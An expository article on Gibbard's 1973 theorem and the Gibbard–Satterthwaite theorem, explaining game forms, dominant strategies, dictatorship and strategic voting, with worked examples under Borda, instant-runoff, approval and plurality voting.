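# Gibbard's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: what they say, what they assume and which voting rules they cover

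## Voting, preferences and the conjecture that every method invites strategy

Gibbard's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem are results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Both concern strategic voting, which means misstating one's preferences on a ballot to get a better result than an honest ballot would bring. Allan Gibbard proved the more general theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). It covers every decision procedure that does not use chance and has at least three possible outcomes. In any such procedure, either one participant is a dictator, able to force any of those outcomes, or some participant will sometimes have no course of action that is best whatever the others do.

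The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting methods in which voters submit rankings. Under any such method with three or more possible winners, some voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by lying about their ranking, unless one voter's favourite always wins. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently of Gibbard in *The existence of a strategy proof voting procedure* (1973). Each of the two theorems covers an enormous class of voting methods, most of which nobody has ever used.

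### Orderings and profiles

A group chooses one item from a set of alternatives, such as candidates for an office, sites for a school or levels of a tax. Each voter has a preference ordering over the alternatives, and *x R y* means that the voter finds *x* at least as good as *y*. The relation *R* is an ordering if it is complete, meaning that *x R y* or *y R x* (or both) holds for any two alternatives, and transitive, meaning that *x R y* and *y R z* imply *x R z*. A voter is indifferent between *x* and *y* if both *x R y* and *y R x* hold, and strictly prefers *x* if only *x R y* holds. Completeness excludes voters who cannot compare two alternatives, and transitivity excludes strict preferences that run in a circle.

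Some theorists allow ties in orderings and others, for simplicity, do not. Three alternatives can be ordered in 6 ways without ties. Salles's *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* counts 13 orderings when ties are allowed: the same 6, another 6 in which two alternatives share a place, and one in which all three are tied. None of these orderings shows how strongly a voter feels. Someone who finds *x* marginally better than *y* may have the same ordering as someone who finds *x* far better.

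A profile is a list of orderings, one for each voter. Three alternatives can be ordered in six ways without ties, so three voters give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 such profiles. A ranked rule, which Gibbard calls a "voting scheme", assigns one winner to every profile. There are 3²¹⁶ different ranked rules for these profiles, a number with 104 digits, which is too many to examine one at a time to find what they all have in common.

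### Six methods

Six voting methods will serve as examples.

- Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
- Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate earns more points the higher a ballot places it (with four candidates, say, 4, 3, 2 and 1), and the highest total wins.
- Under instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate whoever has the fewest first places, passing those ballots to the next surviving choice, until someone has a majority.
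- Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.
- Under score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins.
- Under STAR voting (the letters stand for "score then automatic runoff"), voters also give scores, but the two candidates with the highest totals go into a final, which goes to whichever of them more voters scored above the other.

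The first three are ordinal rules, under which an honest voter's ranking of the candidates, if it has no ties, determines the ballot. The last three are cardinal rules, under which the ballot can also depend on strength of preference or on where a voter sets a cutoff. A general theory has to cover both kinds. Pacuit (2020), in *Introduction to the theory of voting II*, does so by defining a voting rule without fixing the form of the ballot, which may be a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties or an assignment of grades.

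### Gibbard's points example

Gibbard opens the 1973 article with an example of successful lying under the Borda count. Three voters, *a*, *b* and *c*, rank four alternatives, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. Their honest rankings are as follows.

| Voter | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| *b* | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| *c* | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |

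If everyone votes honestly, *x* wins by a point. Voter *c* ranks *x* second and cannot raise *w*, which is already first on the ballot. But *c* can lower *x* by falsely ranking it last and submitting *w y z x*.

| Alternative | Total if *c* is honest | Total if *c* submits *w y z x* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| *w* | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| *y* | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 |
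| *z* | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 |

Now *w* wins, and *c* has gained by lying. If *c* had moved *x* down only one place, with the ballot *w y x z*, then *x* and *w* would have tied on 9. The result also depends on the other voters. Voter *b* has the same preferences as *c* and may well have the same idea. If both submit *w y z x*, then *y* rises to 9 and ties with *w*, although neither voter wanted to help *y*.

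A ranked rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, however rare, some voter can get a preferred winner by submitting a false ranking. A rule under which voters report preferences is strategy-proof if telling the truth is always at least as good for the voter as any lie, whatever the others submit.

The same three voters would have had no reason to lie under plurality or instant-runoff voting. Under both, *w* wins immediately with two of the three first places, which pleases *b* and *c*, and *a* cannot change the result. But a method is strategy-proof only if no voter can gain by lying in any profile. Plurality usually fails this test when a voter's favourite has no chance and the voter does better by voting for the front-runner they dislike less.

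Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under instant-runoff voting. Suppose that three voters rank *x y z*, two rank *y z x* and four rank *z y x*. If all vote honestly, *y* is eliminated first, and *z*, the last choice of the first three voters, then beats *x* by 6 to 3. If just one of those three submits *y x z* instead, *x* has two first places, *y* has three and *z* has four. Now *x* is eliminated, its two ballots pass to *y*, and *y*, the second choice of the voter who switched, beats *z* by 5 to 4.

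With approval voting, it is harder to say what the honest result would be. Suppose *a* approves only *x* in Gibbard's profile. If *b* and *c* approve only *w*, then *w* wins by 2 to 1. If they approve both *w* and *x*, then *x* wins by 3 to 2. Both pairs of ballots are sincere, because neither puts a less preferred alternative above a more preferred one, but they produce different winners. The term "false ranking" therefore does not obviously apply to approval ballots, which is one reason Gibbard's more general theorem does not use it.

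### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, concerns methods that turn a profile into a group ranking of all the alternatives. Suppose there are at least two voters and at least three alternatives, and the group's ranking must be complete and transitive. In the standard version, which Salles sets out, no method can meet the following four conditions together. The method must work for every profile. If every voter strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group must too. The group's order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how the voters order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No single voter's strict preferences may always become the group's.

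The theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite depart from Arrow's setting, in which a group ranks all the alternatives. *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) explains that a group often does not need a full ranking, since in the end it has to pick one alternative. Arrow's conditions also do not address incentives, that is, what a voter stands to gain from a false report.

The two subjects are connected, though, as the points example shows. Voter *c*'s honest and false ballots both place *w* above *x*, so all three voters order *w* and *x* the same way before and after the lie, yet the Borda count reverses the two. This reversal violates independence, and the lie works because of it. Salles notes that all scoring methods of this kind violate the condition.

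### From suspicion to proof

People noticed strategic voting long before anyone had a theory of it. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, trace the discussion back to Pliny the Younger in ancient Rome and Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages. Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century Frenchman after whom the points method is named, supposedly told critics that the scheme was only for honest men. Shah repeats this line in lecture slides without giving a source. According to Barberà and colleagues, Arrow mentioned the problem but did not analyse it.

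In *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules*, the economist William Vickrey (1960) began with a proof of Arrow's theorem, asked which of its conditions one might relax, and devoted a section to strategic misrepresentation. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of seminar slides on Gibbard's 1973 article, divides Vickrey's contribution into an implication and a conjecture. The implication is that if a method satisfies independence and positive association, nobody can manipulate it. Positive association means that an alternative never falls in the group's ranking because voters have moved it up in theirs.

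To see why the implication holds, suppose that the group elects whatever stands first in its ranking, that honest ballots elect *x*, and that some voter would prefer *y*. By independence, this voter's ballot affects the group's order of *x* and *y* only through the voter's own order of the two. The honest ballot already ranks *y* above *x*, so changing that order can only favour *x*, and by positive association such a change cannot push *x* below *y*. The voter therefore cannot elect *y* by lying.

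Vickrey conjectured the converse, that a method nobody can manipulate must satisfy independence and positive association. This direction is much harder to prove because it requires deriving a property of the method's structure from a fact about incentives. If immunity to strategy does imply independence, then by Arrow's theorem any strategy-proof method for choosing among three or more alternatives, each of which can win, would have to be a dictatorship.

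*William S. Vickrey*, Drèze's (1998) memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes an auction that Vickrey analysed in the early 1960s, in which the highest bidder gets the object but pays only the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is best, because bidding above one's true valuation risks buying at a loss and bidding below it risks missing a bargain. Vickrey was therefore not pessimistic about honesty in general, and it was reasonable to wonder whether some voting method might also make honesty the best strategy.

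In *Stability in voting*, Dummett and Farquharson (1961) thought it unlikely that there was any voting procedure in which "it can never be advantageous for any voter to ...". Michael Dummett was a philosopher at Oxford, and Robin Farquharson had been writing on the theory of voting since 1955. Their article mainly treats voting as a game in which majorities can combine to get their way. It gives a condition on voters' preferences that ensures a stable result and is weaker than one the economist Duncan Black had proposed. The remark about strategic voting comes in the opening pages, where they explain why they don't assume that everyone votes sincerely. Salles, who came across it as a doctoral student in the 1970s, regards it as a clear statement, made in passing, of what became the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

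The conjecture that every voting method invites strategy is fair if read generously, but false if taken literally. If one fixed voter's favourite always wins, that voter has no reason to lie and no other voter can affect the result. Lying is equally pointless if the same alternative wins whatever the ballots contain, and a majority vote between two alternatives gives nobody a reason to lie either. The conjecture lacked both a proof and an exact list of exceptions.

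Gibbard supplied both in July 1973 in *Econometrica*, the journal that had published Dummett and Farquharson's article. Gibbard wrote that the theorems should surprise no one, since so many methods in common use were already known to be manipulable. The proof used Arrow's theorem and a wider class of procedures, which Gibbard called game forms, in which participants need not submit rankings.

Satterthwaite also reached the result for ranked ballots in 1973, in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He published the better-known article, "Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions", in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1975. Eichinger (2009) reports in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* that Satterthwaite wrote the article after reading Gibbard's proof, so the claim that the two men discovered the result independently depends on the thesis.

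The article also addressed a part of Vickrey's conjecture that Gibbard had left unproved. Gibbard had shown that every strategy-proof ranked rule with at least three possible winners has an underlying group ranking that satisfies independence. According to Vlek, Satterthwaite pointed out that this ranking can also be proved to be unique and to satisfy positive association, which Gibbard had not shown.

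## What Gibbard's 1973 theorem says

Gibbard derived the result about rankings from the more general theorem about game forms.

### Game forms

Game theorists describe a game by listing the players, each player's strategies, the outcome of every combination of strategies, and the players' preferences over the outcomes. A game form is the same description without the preferences. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, credits Gibbard with introducing the concept explicitly, and regards game forms, rather than games, as the proper way to represent voting procedures and constitutions. That seems right, because an electoral law fixes what voters may do and who then wins, and it doesn't change when voters change their minds about the candidates.

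Formally, there are *n* participants, and participant *k* has a set *S*ₖ of strategies. A game form is a function

*g* : *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₙ → *X*

which takes one strategy from each participant and returns a single member of the set *X* of outcomes. Participants need not all have the same strategies. A chair with a casting vote, for example, can do things that an ordinary member cannot.

Suppose three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c* by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. The table shows this game form from one voter's position. Each row is a vote she might cast, each column is a pair of votes the other two might cast, and each cell shows the winner.

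| Her vote | *a*, *a* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *c* | *b*, *b* | *b*, *c* | *c*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| *c* | *a* | *a* | *c* | *b* | *c* | *c* |

One can draw such a table for any participant in any game form, although for a real election it would be absurdly large.

### Dominant strategies and dictators

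A strategy is dominant for a participant if it serves her at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the others do. In the table, a dominant strategy is a row whose entry in every column is one she likes at least as much as any other entry in that column. A voter with such a row doesn't need to know or guess what the others will do.

To put this in symbols, let *s* be a combination of strategies, one for each participant, and let *s*/*t* be the combination that results if participant *k* switches to *t* while everyone else stays put. For a participant *k* with preference ordering *R*, the strategy *t* is dominant if

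*g*(*s*/*t*) *R* *g*(*s*) for every combination *s*.

A game form is straightforward if every participant has a dominant strategy for every ordering they might hold. The strategy may depend on the participant's own ordering but not on what the others do.

Miller's entry defines a straightforward game form as one that gives every player an "undominated" strategy, a much weaker requirement than Gibbard's. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy is at least as good whatever the other players do and better in at least one case. Any player with a finite number of strategies has at least one undominated strategy, so on Miller's wording every ordinary voting method would be straightforward and the theorem would be false.

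Strength of preference plays no part in the theorem. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, requires a dominant strategy for each player "whatever his utilities", where utilities are numbers that measure how much a player values each outcome. But when chance plays no role, each comparison is between two definite outcomes, and only their order matters. A voter who detests *c* and a voter who finds *c* slightly worse than *b* have the same dominant strategies, if any, provided they rank the candidates in the same order. This holds even when the ballot lets them express how strong their preferences are.

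The range of a game form is the set of outcomes it can produce. A dictator is a participant who has, for each outcome *x* in the range, a strategy that yields *x* whatever the others do. A dictator's table therefore has, for each possible outcome, a row containing only that outcome. The plurality table has no such row for any candidate, so this voter is not a dictator. The other two voters face identical tables, so they are not dictators either.

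### The theorem and its conditions

Gibbard's theorem, in the form in which Vlek states it, is: "Every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial."

If a game form has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, then some participant has a possible preference ordering for which no strategy is dominant.

The theorem requires **at least three possible outcomes** in the range, which is the set of outcomes that some combination of votes can produce. An election with ten names on the ballot does not meet this condition if the rules allow only two of them to win. The condition is needed because a majority vote between two candidates is straightforward and has no dictator.

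The definition of a dictator also depends on the range. Suppose the agenda lists *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, but the chair picks one of the first three and nobody else has any say. Everyone has a dominant strategy, since the chair can name the one they like best of the three and the others cannot affect the outcome. There are three possible outcomes, but the chair cannot force *d*. If a dictator had to be able to force everything on the agenda, this procedure would be a counterexample to the theorem.

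The condition requires a voter to have a dominant strategy for **every ordering** she might have, and the plurality table shows that she has one for some orderings but not others. Voting for *a* is a dominant strategy for a voter who prefers *a* to *b* to *c*, because the first row gives her the best winner she can get in every column. A voter who prefers *c* to *b* to *a* has no dominant strategy. If the others vote for *a* and *b*, she has to vote for *b*, because a vote for *c* produces a three-way tie that *a* wins. If the others vote for *a* and *c*, she has to vote for *c*.

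In this small election, voters with four of the six orderings without ties have a dominant strategy, which is to vote for their favourite. Voters with the other two orderings, which rank *a* last, have none. So if the organisers could be certain that nobody would ever rank *a* last or be indifferent between candidates, plurality would give all three voters a dominant strategy. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, but a straightforward game form must give every voter a dominant strategy for every ordering they might have.

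The function *g* returns a single outcome, without chance, for each combination of strategies, so any rule for breaking ties is part of the game form. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, recalls arguing in the earlier article that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate a method that allows ties until one knows how the ties are broken. In the plurality example, for instance, if ties had gone to the last candidate in the alphabet, the troublesome orderings would have been the two with *c* at the bottom.

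### Approval voting with three voters

Approval voting is a good test of the definitions, because an approval ballot is not a ranking. Again there are three voters and three candidates, and ties go to the tied candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Each voter has eight possible ballots, counting those that approve nobody or everybody. A voter's full table therefore has 8 × 8 = 64 columns, one for each way the other two can vote, but only two of those columns are needed here.

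Suppose she prefers *a* to *b* to *c*. In one case, the other two voters approve {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, so before she votes *a* has one approval, *b* has two and *c* has none. In the other case, they approve {*c*} and {*b*, *c*}, so *a* has none, *b* has one and *c* has two.

| Her ballot | Winner if the others approve {*b*} and {*a*, *b*} | Winner if the others approve {*c*} and {*b*, *c*} |
|---|---|---|
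| nobody | *b* | *c* |
| {*a*} | *a* | *c* |
| {*b*} | *b* | *b* |
| {*c*} | *b* | *c* |
| {*a*, *b*} | *b* | *b* |
| {*a*, *c*} | *a* | *c* |
| {*b*, *c*} | *b* | *c* |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *b* | *c* |

In the first case she can elect her favourite, *a*, only by approving *a* and not *b*, so that *a* ties with *b* and wins the tie-break. In the second case *a* cannot win, because it can get at most one approval and *c* already has two. The best outcome she can get is then *b*, and she must approve *b* and not *c* to elect it. No ballot can both approve *b* and leave it out, so she has no dominant strategy.

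We could have known without the table that some voter would be in this position. All three candidates can win, and nobody is a dictator, because if two voters approve only *c*, the third cannot elect *a* or *b*. The theorem then implies that at least one voter lacks a dominant strategy for at least one ordering, but we can't infer from it which voter, which ordering or how often the problem would come up.

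### Other ballots, and procedures with several rounds

The strategy sets in Gibbard's definition may contain anything. Under approval voting a strategy is a set of candidates, and under score voting it is a list of numbers. *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (Durand, 2015) describes parity voting, in which a strategy is a black or white ball that the voter puts in a box. Candidate *a* wins if the number of black balls is odd, and *b* wins if it is even. A black ball does not report a preference in any ordinary sense, but parity voting is still a game form. The theorem does not apply to it because it has only two outcomes. It would apply to a version in which each voter writes down 0, 1 or 2 and the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 determines which of three candidates wins.

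In *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (2012), Durand, Mathieu and Noirie also define a voting system as a function on arbitrary strategy sets, and they remark that much of the literature considers only rankings without ties. Gibbard's theorem does not have that restriction, so a new kind of ballot does not require a new theorem.

The definition also covers procedures in which people act more than once, even though *g* takes just one strategy from each participant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player's pure strategy specifies a choice for each time the player has to choose. In an election with two rounds, a strategy is therefore a complete plan, such as "vote for *x* first, then for *x* again if *x* is still in, and otherwise for *y*". Together, the voters' plans determine what happens in each round and who wins. The whole procedure is thus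 a function from plans to winners, which makes it a game form. Voters do not have to think ahead, as long as whatever they do could have come from some plan.

This matters in the exhaustive ballot, a procedure Durand and colleagues describe. In each round, every voter names one of the remaining candidates, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, until one is left. Instant-runoff voting follows the same steps using a single ranking from each voter, and the two procedures give the same winner if everyone votes sincerely. But in an exhaustive ballot, a voter can vote in ways that don't fit any single ranking.

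With three candidates, a plan includes one of three possible first-round votes and one of two possible second-round votes for each of the three pairs that might be left. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 plans, even if voters ignore the first-round totals. Only six of the 24 correspond to rankings, and the others can be useful. Suppose that when two candidates tie for the fewest votes, the one later in the alphabet drops out, and that eleven voters have these preferences.

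| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | *x y z* |
| 3 | *z y x* |
| 2 | *y z x* |
| 1 | *y x z* |

If everyone votes sincerely, *x* gets 5 votes in the first round, and *y* and *z* get 3 each. *z* drops out, and *y* beats *x* by 6 to 5 in the second round. But if one of the five supporters of *x* votes for *z* in the first round, the totals become 4 for *x*, 4 for *z* and 3 for *y*, so *y* drops out. That voter goes back to *x* in the second round, and *x* beats *z* by 6 to 5.

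Under instant-runoff voting, none of the six rankings she could submit elects *x*. If she ranks *x* or *y* first, *y* wins. If she ranks *z* first, *y* is eliminated, but her ballot stays with *z*, who beats *x* by 6 to 5. A theorem about rankings alone would therefore not cover what this voter did.

Contingency plans also make dominance harder to achieve. If voters can see each other's first-round votes, one voter may plan to support *x* in the second round only if another named *x* in the first. A dominant plan must be a best reply even to plans like this, however spiteful or silly.

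### Why the theorem is not about lying

The function *g* gives the winner for each combination of ballots but doesn't specify what a ballot means. The theorem's conclusion is therefore about the lack of dominant strategies, not about lying. In Miller's view, proving the general result first let Gibbard neatly avoid the awkward questions of what exactly counts as a voting procedure and what exactly counts as an insincere vote.

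To speak of manipulation one has to add something to the game form. As Vlek sets it out, the addition is a function σₖ for each participant *k*, which takes every preference ordering to the strategy that honestly represents it. If the participants' orderings are *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ, the honest outcome is

*v*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) = *g*(σ₁(*R*₁), …, σₙ(*R*ₙ)),

and participant *k* manipulates by playing something other than σₖ(*R*ₖ) and getting an outcome she prefers to this one. Durand and colleagues add a "sincerity function" for the same purpose, but theirs starts from the voter's utilities, so that the honest ballot can depend on strength of preference as well as on order. For score voting that is the more natural choice.

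The choice of these functions is partly a matter of convention. Durand illustrates this with what he calls inverted majority voting. Each voter is supposed to name the one of two candidates she prefers, and the officials count her vote for the other. A voter who prefers *a* should therefore write *b*. If writing *b* is a lie, the method is manipulable and almost everyone has a reason to lie. But a ballot marked *b* could also be described as a veto against *b*, and then the same voter is honest. Both descriptions fit the same game form, which is straightforward.

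For this reason Durand thinks that straightforwardness is the more basic property. People complain that strategic voting forces voters to find out how others will vote, favours the well informed, and gives pollsters and the media questionable power. Inverted majority voting has none of these faults, even if every ballot in it is called a lie, whereas parity voting has all of them in an extreme form. A voter who knows the colour of every other ball can decide the election alone, and a voter who doesn't know has essentially no idea which ball to use. The faults therefore come from the lack of a dominant strategy. Durand's argument is convincing on these complaints, although it will not satisfy someone who objects to lying as such.

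### A dictator does not make a game form straightforward

A straightforward game form with three or more possible outcomes must have a dictator, but not every game form with a dictator is straightforward.

Suppose voter 1 may either name the winner or abstain. If she abstains, voters 2 and 3 choose among *a*, *b* and *c* by a Borda count with 3, 2 and 1 points, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 is a dictator, since she can force any of the three outcomes by naming it. Naming her favourite is a dominant strategy for her.

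Voter 2 is less fortunate. Say that she prefers *c* to *b* to *a*, and that voter 1 abstains.

- If voter 3 submits the ranking *b c a*, voter 2 can elect *c*, but only with the ballot *c a b*. Her true ranking, *c b a*, would leave *b* and *c* tied on 5 points, and *b* would win the tie.
- If voter 3 submits *a b c*, then *c* cannot win. Voter 2 can still elect *b*, but only with the ballot *b c a*. With her true ranking all three candidates would have 4 points, and *a* would win.

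No ballot is best in both cases, so voter 2 has no dominant strategy and the game form is not straightforward, whether or not it has a dictator.

The strategic problems of the name-or-abstain procedure come from the Borda count that voters 2 and 3 are left with when voter 1 abstains, not from the fact that they sometimes have a say. Gibbard's 1977 article describes a serial dictatorship in which a fixed dictator always gets their first choice. If several alternatives tie for first place, a "prime henchman" picks the one he likes best among them, and any remaining ties go to whichever alternative comes first on a fixed list. The henchman has influence whenever the dictator is indifferent, but no one can gain by misreporting, since the henchman only chooses from what the dictator has left open.

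The name-or-abstain procedure is also a counterexample to Durand's claim that no definition of sincere voting can make a voting system immune to manipulation if the system is not straightforward. Durand's test for manipulation assumes that everyone outside the manipulating group votes sincerely. Suppose we define voter 1's sincere vote as naming her favourite. She never has a reason to vote otherwise, and when she votes this way, the ballots of voters 2 and 3 have no effect. Nobody can therefore gain by voting insincerely, alone or in a group. Voter 2 still has no dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy must be best against everything the others could do, and voter 1 could abstain.

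## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for ranked ballots

A ranked rule is a game form in which every strategy is a ranking of the alternatives. A voter's honest ballot is then her own ranking, so we need no separate convention about what honesty means.

### Manipulation and dictators

A ranked rule is manipulable only if a single voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) uses a stylised version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida as an example. George W. Bush has 49% of the first places, Al Gore has 40% and Ralph Nader has 11%, and Nader's supporters all rank Gore second. Bush wins under plurality, but Gore would have won by 51% to 49% if Nader's supporters had all voted for him. None of them could have changed the result alone, so no voter can manipulate plurality at this profile. Plurality is manipulable because of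 other profiles, such as one in which Bush and Gore tie and the tie goes to Bush, where a single Nader supporter could make Gore win by voting for him.

A dictator of a ranked rule is a voter whose favourite in the range always wins. If she has several equal favourites in the range, the winner is always one of them. This definition is stricter than the one for game forms, where a dictator only has to be able to force each outcome. For example, if a rule elects whichever alternative voter 1 ranks last, she can force any outcome and is therefore a dictator of the game form. She is not a dictator of the ranked rule, because her favourite loses whenever she votes honestly. The rule is manipulable, since she can elect her favourite by reversing her ranking.

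The definition of a dictator also needs the words "in the range". Barberà and colleagues define a dictator as someone who always likes the winner at least as much as every listed alternative, including those that cannot win. On that definition, a chair who may choose among only three of the four listed alternatives is not a dictator, so this procedure would be a counterexample to the theorem as they state it. The error makes no difference when every alternative can win, which they say is the case they usually consider.

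### The theorem and its textbook versions

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a ranked rule with at least three possible winners is manipulable unless it has a dictator.

Textbooks and lecture notes often state the theorem with a different assumption about which alternatives can win. Three versions are common.

- In the range version, at least three alternatives can win. Gibbard and Satterthwaite both proved this version.
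- In the "onto" version, there are at least three alternatives and every one of them can win. Endriss states the theorem this way.
- In the unanimity version, there are at least three alternatives, and an alternative that every voter ranks first always wins. Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, uses this version, as do the lecture notes of Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, which follow Sen's proof.

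The range version has the weakest assumption and so covers the most rules. If a rule always elects an alternative that every voter ranks first, then every alternative can win, because the voters could all rank it first. If every alternative can win and there are three or more, then at least three can win. Neither implication holds in reverse. A rule that takes rankings of ten candidates but can elect only nine of them, perhaps because one is too young for the office, falls directly under the range version only.

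In *Alternatives vs. Outcomes*, Weber imagines a reader who knows only the onto version and hopes to get around the theorem by adding a dummy candidate who can never win. Voters would have to rank the dummy too, but that would be a minor inconvenience in return for a strategy-proof rule without a dictator. The reader could easily have learned the onto version, which Weber found in Wikipedia in 2009 and in Tobias Nipkow's computer-checked proof of the theorem.

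Weber closes the loophole with a lemma about strict rankings, which are rankings without ties. Under a strategy-proof rule, a voter cannot change the winner by moving alternatives that cannot win. Suppose two of a voter's ballots order the possible winners the same way, but *x* wins with the first and *y* with the second. If the first ballot is honest, strategy-proofness implies that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*. If the second is honest, she likes *y* at least as much as *x*. But both ballots order *x* and *y* the same way, and neither contains ties, so *x* and *y* must be the same alternative.

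We can therefore ask voters to rank only the possible winners, add the others at the bottom of each ballot in a fixed order, and apply the original rule. By the lemma, the winner is the same as before. The new rule is strategy-proof and every alternative on its ballots can win, so by the onto version it has a dictator. That voter is also a dictator of the original rule, so adding a dummy candidate does not exempt a rule from the theorem.

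The onto version in turn follows from the unanimity version, because a strategy-proof rule always respects unanimity among the possible winners. Eichinger presents Satterthwaite's argument for this. Suppose *x* is every voter's favourite in the range but something else wins. Since *x* is in the range, it wins in some other profile. If the voters switch one at a time to their ballots from that profile, the winner changes to *x* at some point. The voter whose switch makes *x* win could therefore elect her favourite by lying.

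### Ties in the rankings, and the converse

If voters submit strict rankings, the converse of the theorem also holds, so every ranked rule with a dictator is strategy-proof. The dictator cannot gain by lying because her favourite in the range wins when she is honest, and the other voters cannot gain because their ballots have no effect. Sen and Satterthwaite therefore state the theorem for strict rankings as an "if and only if".

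The theorem still holds when voters may rank alternatives as equal. Weber writes that the results extend easily to such rankings, but the lemma about alternatives that cannot win does not extend as it stands. Suppose voter 1 dictates among *a*, *b* and *c*, and *d* can never win. Whenever she ranks *a* and *b* equal and above *c*, the rule elects *a* if she places *d* above them and *b* otherwise. The position of *d* then affects the result, but nobody has a reason to lie, because voter 1 doesn't mind whether *a* or *b* wins.

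A different argument covers ties. Suppose a strategy-proof rule accepts ballots with ties and has at least three possible winners, and that *x* wins at some profile. Suppose the voters then replace their ballots, one at a time, with strict rankings that put *x* first. *x* still wins after each replacement, because otherwise a voter whose honest ranking was the new one could make *x* win by submitting the old one. So any alternative that can win can also win when every ballot is strict. By the theorem for strict rankings, some voter *k* is a dictator as long as every ballot is strict.

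We must still show that voter *k* is a dictator when ballots contain ties. Suppose *y* wins although voter *k* strictly prefers another possible winner, *x*. If all the other voters switch to strict rankings with *y* first, *y* still wins, for the reason just given. But if voter *k* now submits a strict ranking with *x* first, no ballot contains a tie, so voter *k* dictates and *x* wins. Voter *k* would therefore gain by lying, which is impossible under a strategy-proof rule.

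The converse can fail when voters may submit ties. Suppose there are three voters, and voter 1's favourite wins if she has only one. If she has several, voters 2 and 3 choose among them by a Borda count, with ties in the count broken alphabetically. Voter 1 is a dictator, since one of her favourites always wins. Now suppose she is indifferent between *a*, *b* and *c*, voter 2's honest ranking is *c b a* and voter 3 submits *b c a*. If voter 2 is honest, *b* and *c* tie on 5 points and *b* wins. If voter 2 submits *c a b* instead, *c* wins with 5 points to 4 for *b*, so the rule is manipulable even though it has a dictator.

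The problem is how the rule chooses among voter 1's favourites. Gibbard's serial dictatorship avoids it by letting a fixed second voter break the dictator's ties. When the dictator has exactly two favourites, the other voters could instead decide between them by majority vote, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, describe the strategy-proof rules for rankings with ties as a combination of sequential dictatorship and voting by committees. There are therefore many strategy-proof rules when rankings can include ties, but each still has a dictator if at least three alternatives can win.

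### What Satterthwaite added

As Sen notes, Satterthwaite's proof is direct, whereas Gibbard's uses Arrow's theorem. Satterthwaite starts with three alternatives and strict rankings and adds voters one at a time.

In Eichinger's outline, the last voter has six possible ballots, so a rule for *n* + 1 voters consists of six rules for *n* voters, one for each ballot. If any of the six gave one of the *n* voters a reason to lie, the whole rule would too, so each of the six must be strategy-proof. By the result already proved for *n* voters, each either has a dictator over all three alternatives or never elects at least one of them.

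Satterthwaite then considered which combinations of the six rules give the last voter no reason to lie. Suppose the last voter prefers *x* to *z* to *y*, an honest ballot would elect *y*, and the ballot *x y z* would elect *x*. Satterthwaite discarded any combination that allows this, because it is manipulable. Seventeen classes of combinations survived, and every rule in them again either has a dictator or has an alternative that it never elects. The 1975 article refers readers to the thesis for the many cases, and Eichinger asks whether there is a more principled way to eliminate them. A separate induction extends the result to more than three alternatives.

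The article's other main contribution is a correspondence between strategy-proof rules and Arrow's conditions. Vlek lists Satterthwaite's version of those conditions as independence of irrelevant alternatives, non-dictatorship, citizens' sovereignty and non-negative responsiveness. Citizens' sovereignty means that the voters' ballots, and not the method alone, determine how the group ranks any two alternatives. Non-negative responsiveness is what Vickrey called positive association.

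When ballots are strict and there are at least three alternatives, each of which can win, every strategy-proof ranked rule corresponds to exactly one method of forming a complete and transitive group ranking that satisfies all of these conditions except, possibly, non-dictatorship. The rule elects the top alternative in that ranking. Conversely, electing the top alternative under any such method gives a strategy-proof rule. This sharpens what Vickrey had argued and conjectured. Satterthwaite was working on it by March 1974, when his discussion paper *Strategy Proofness and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* appeared with "existence and equivalence theorems" in its subtitle.

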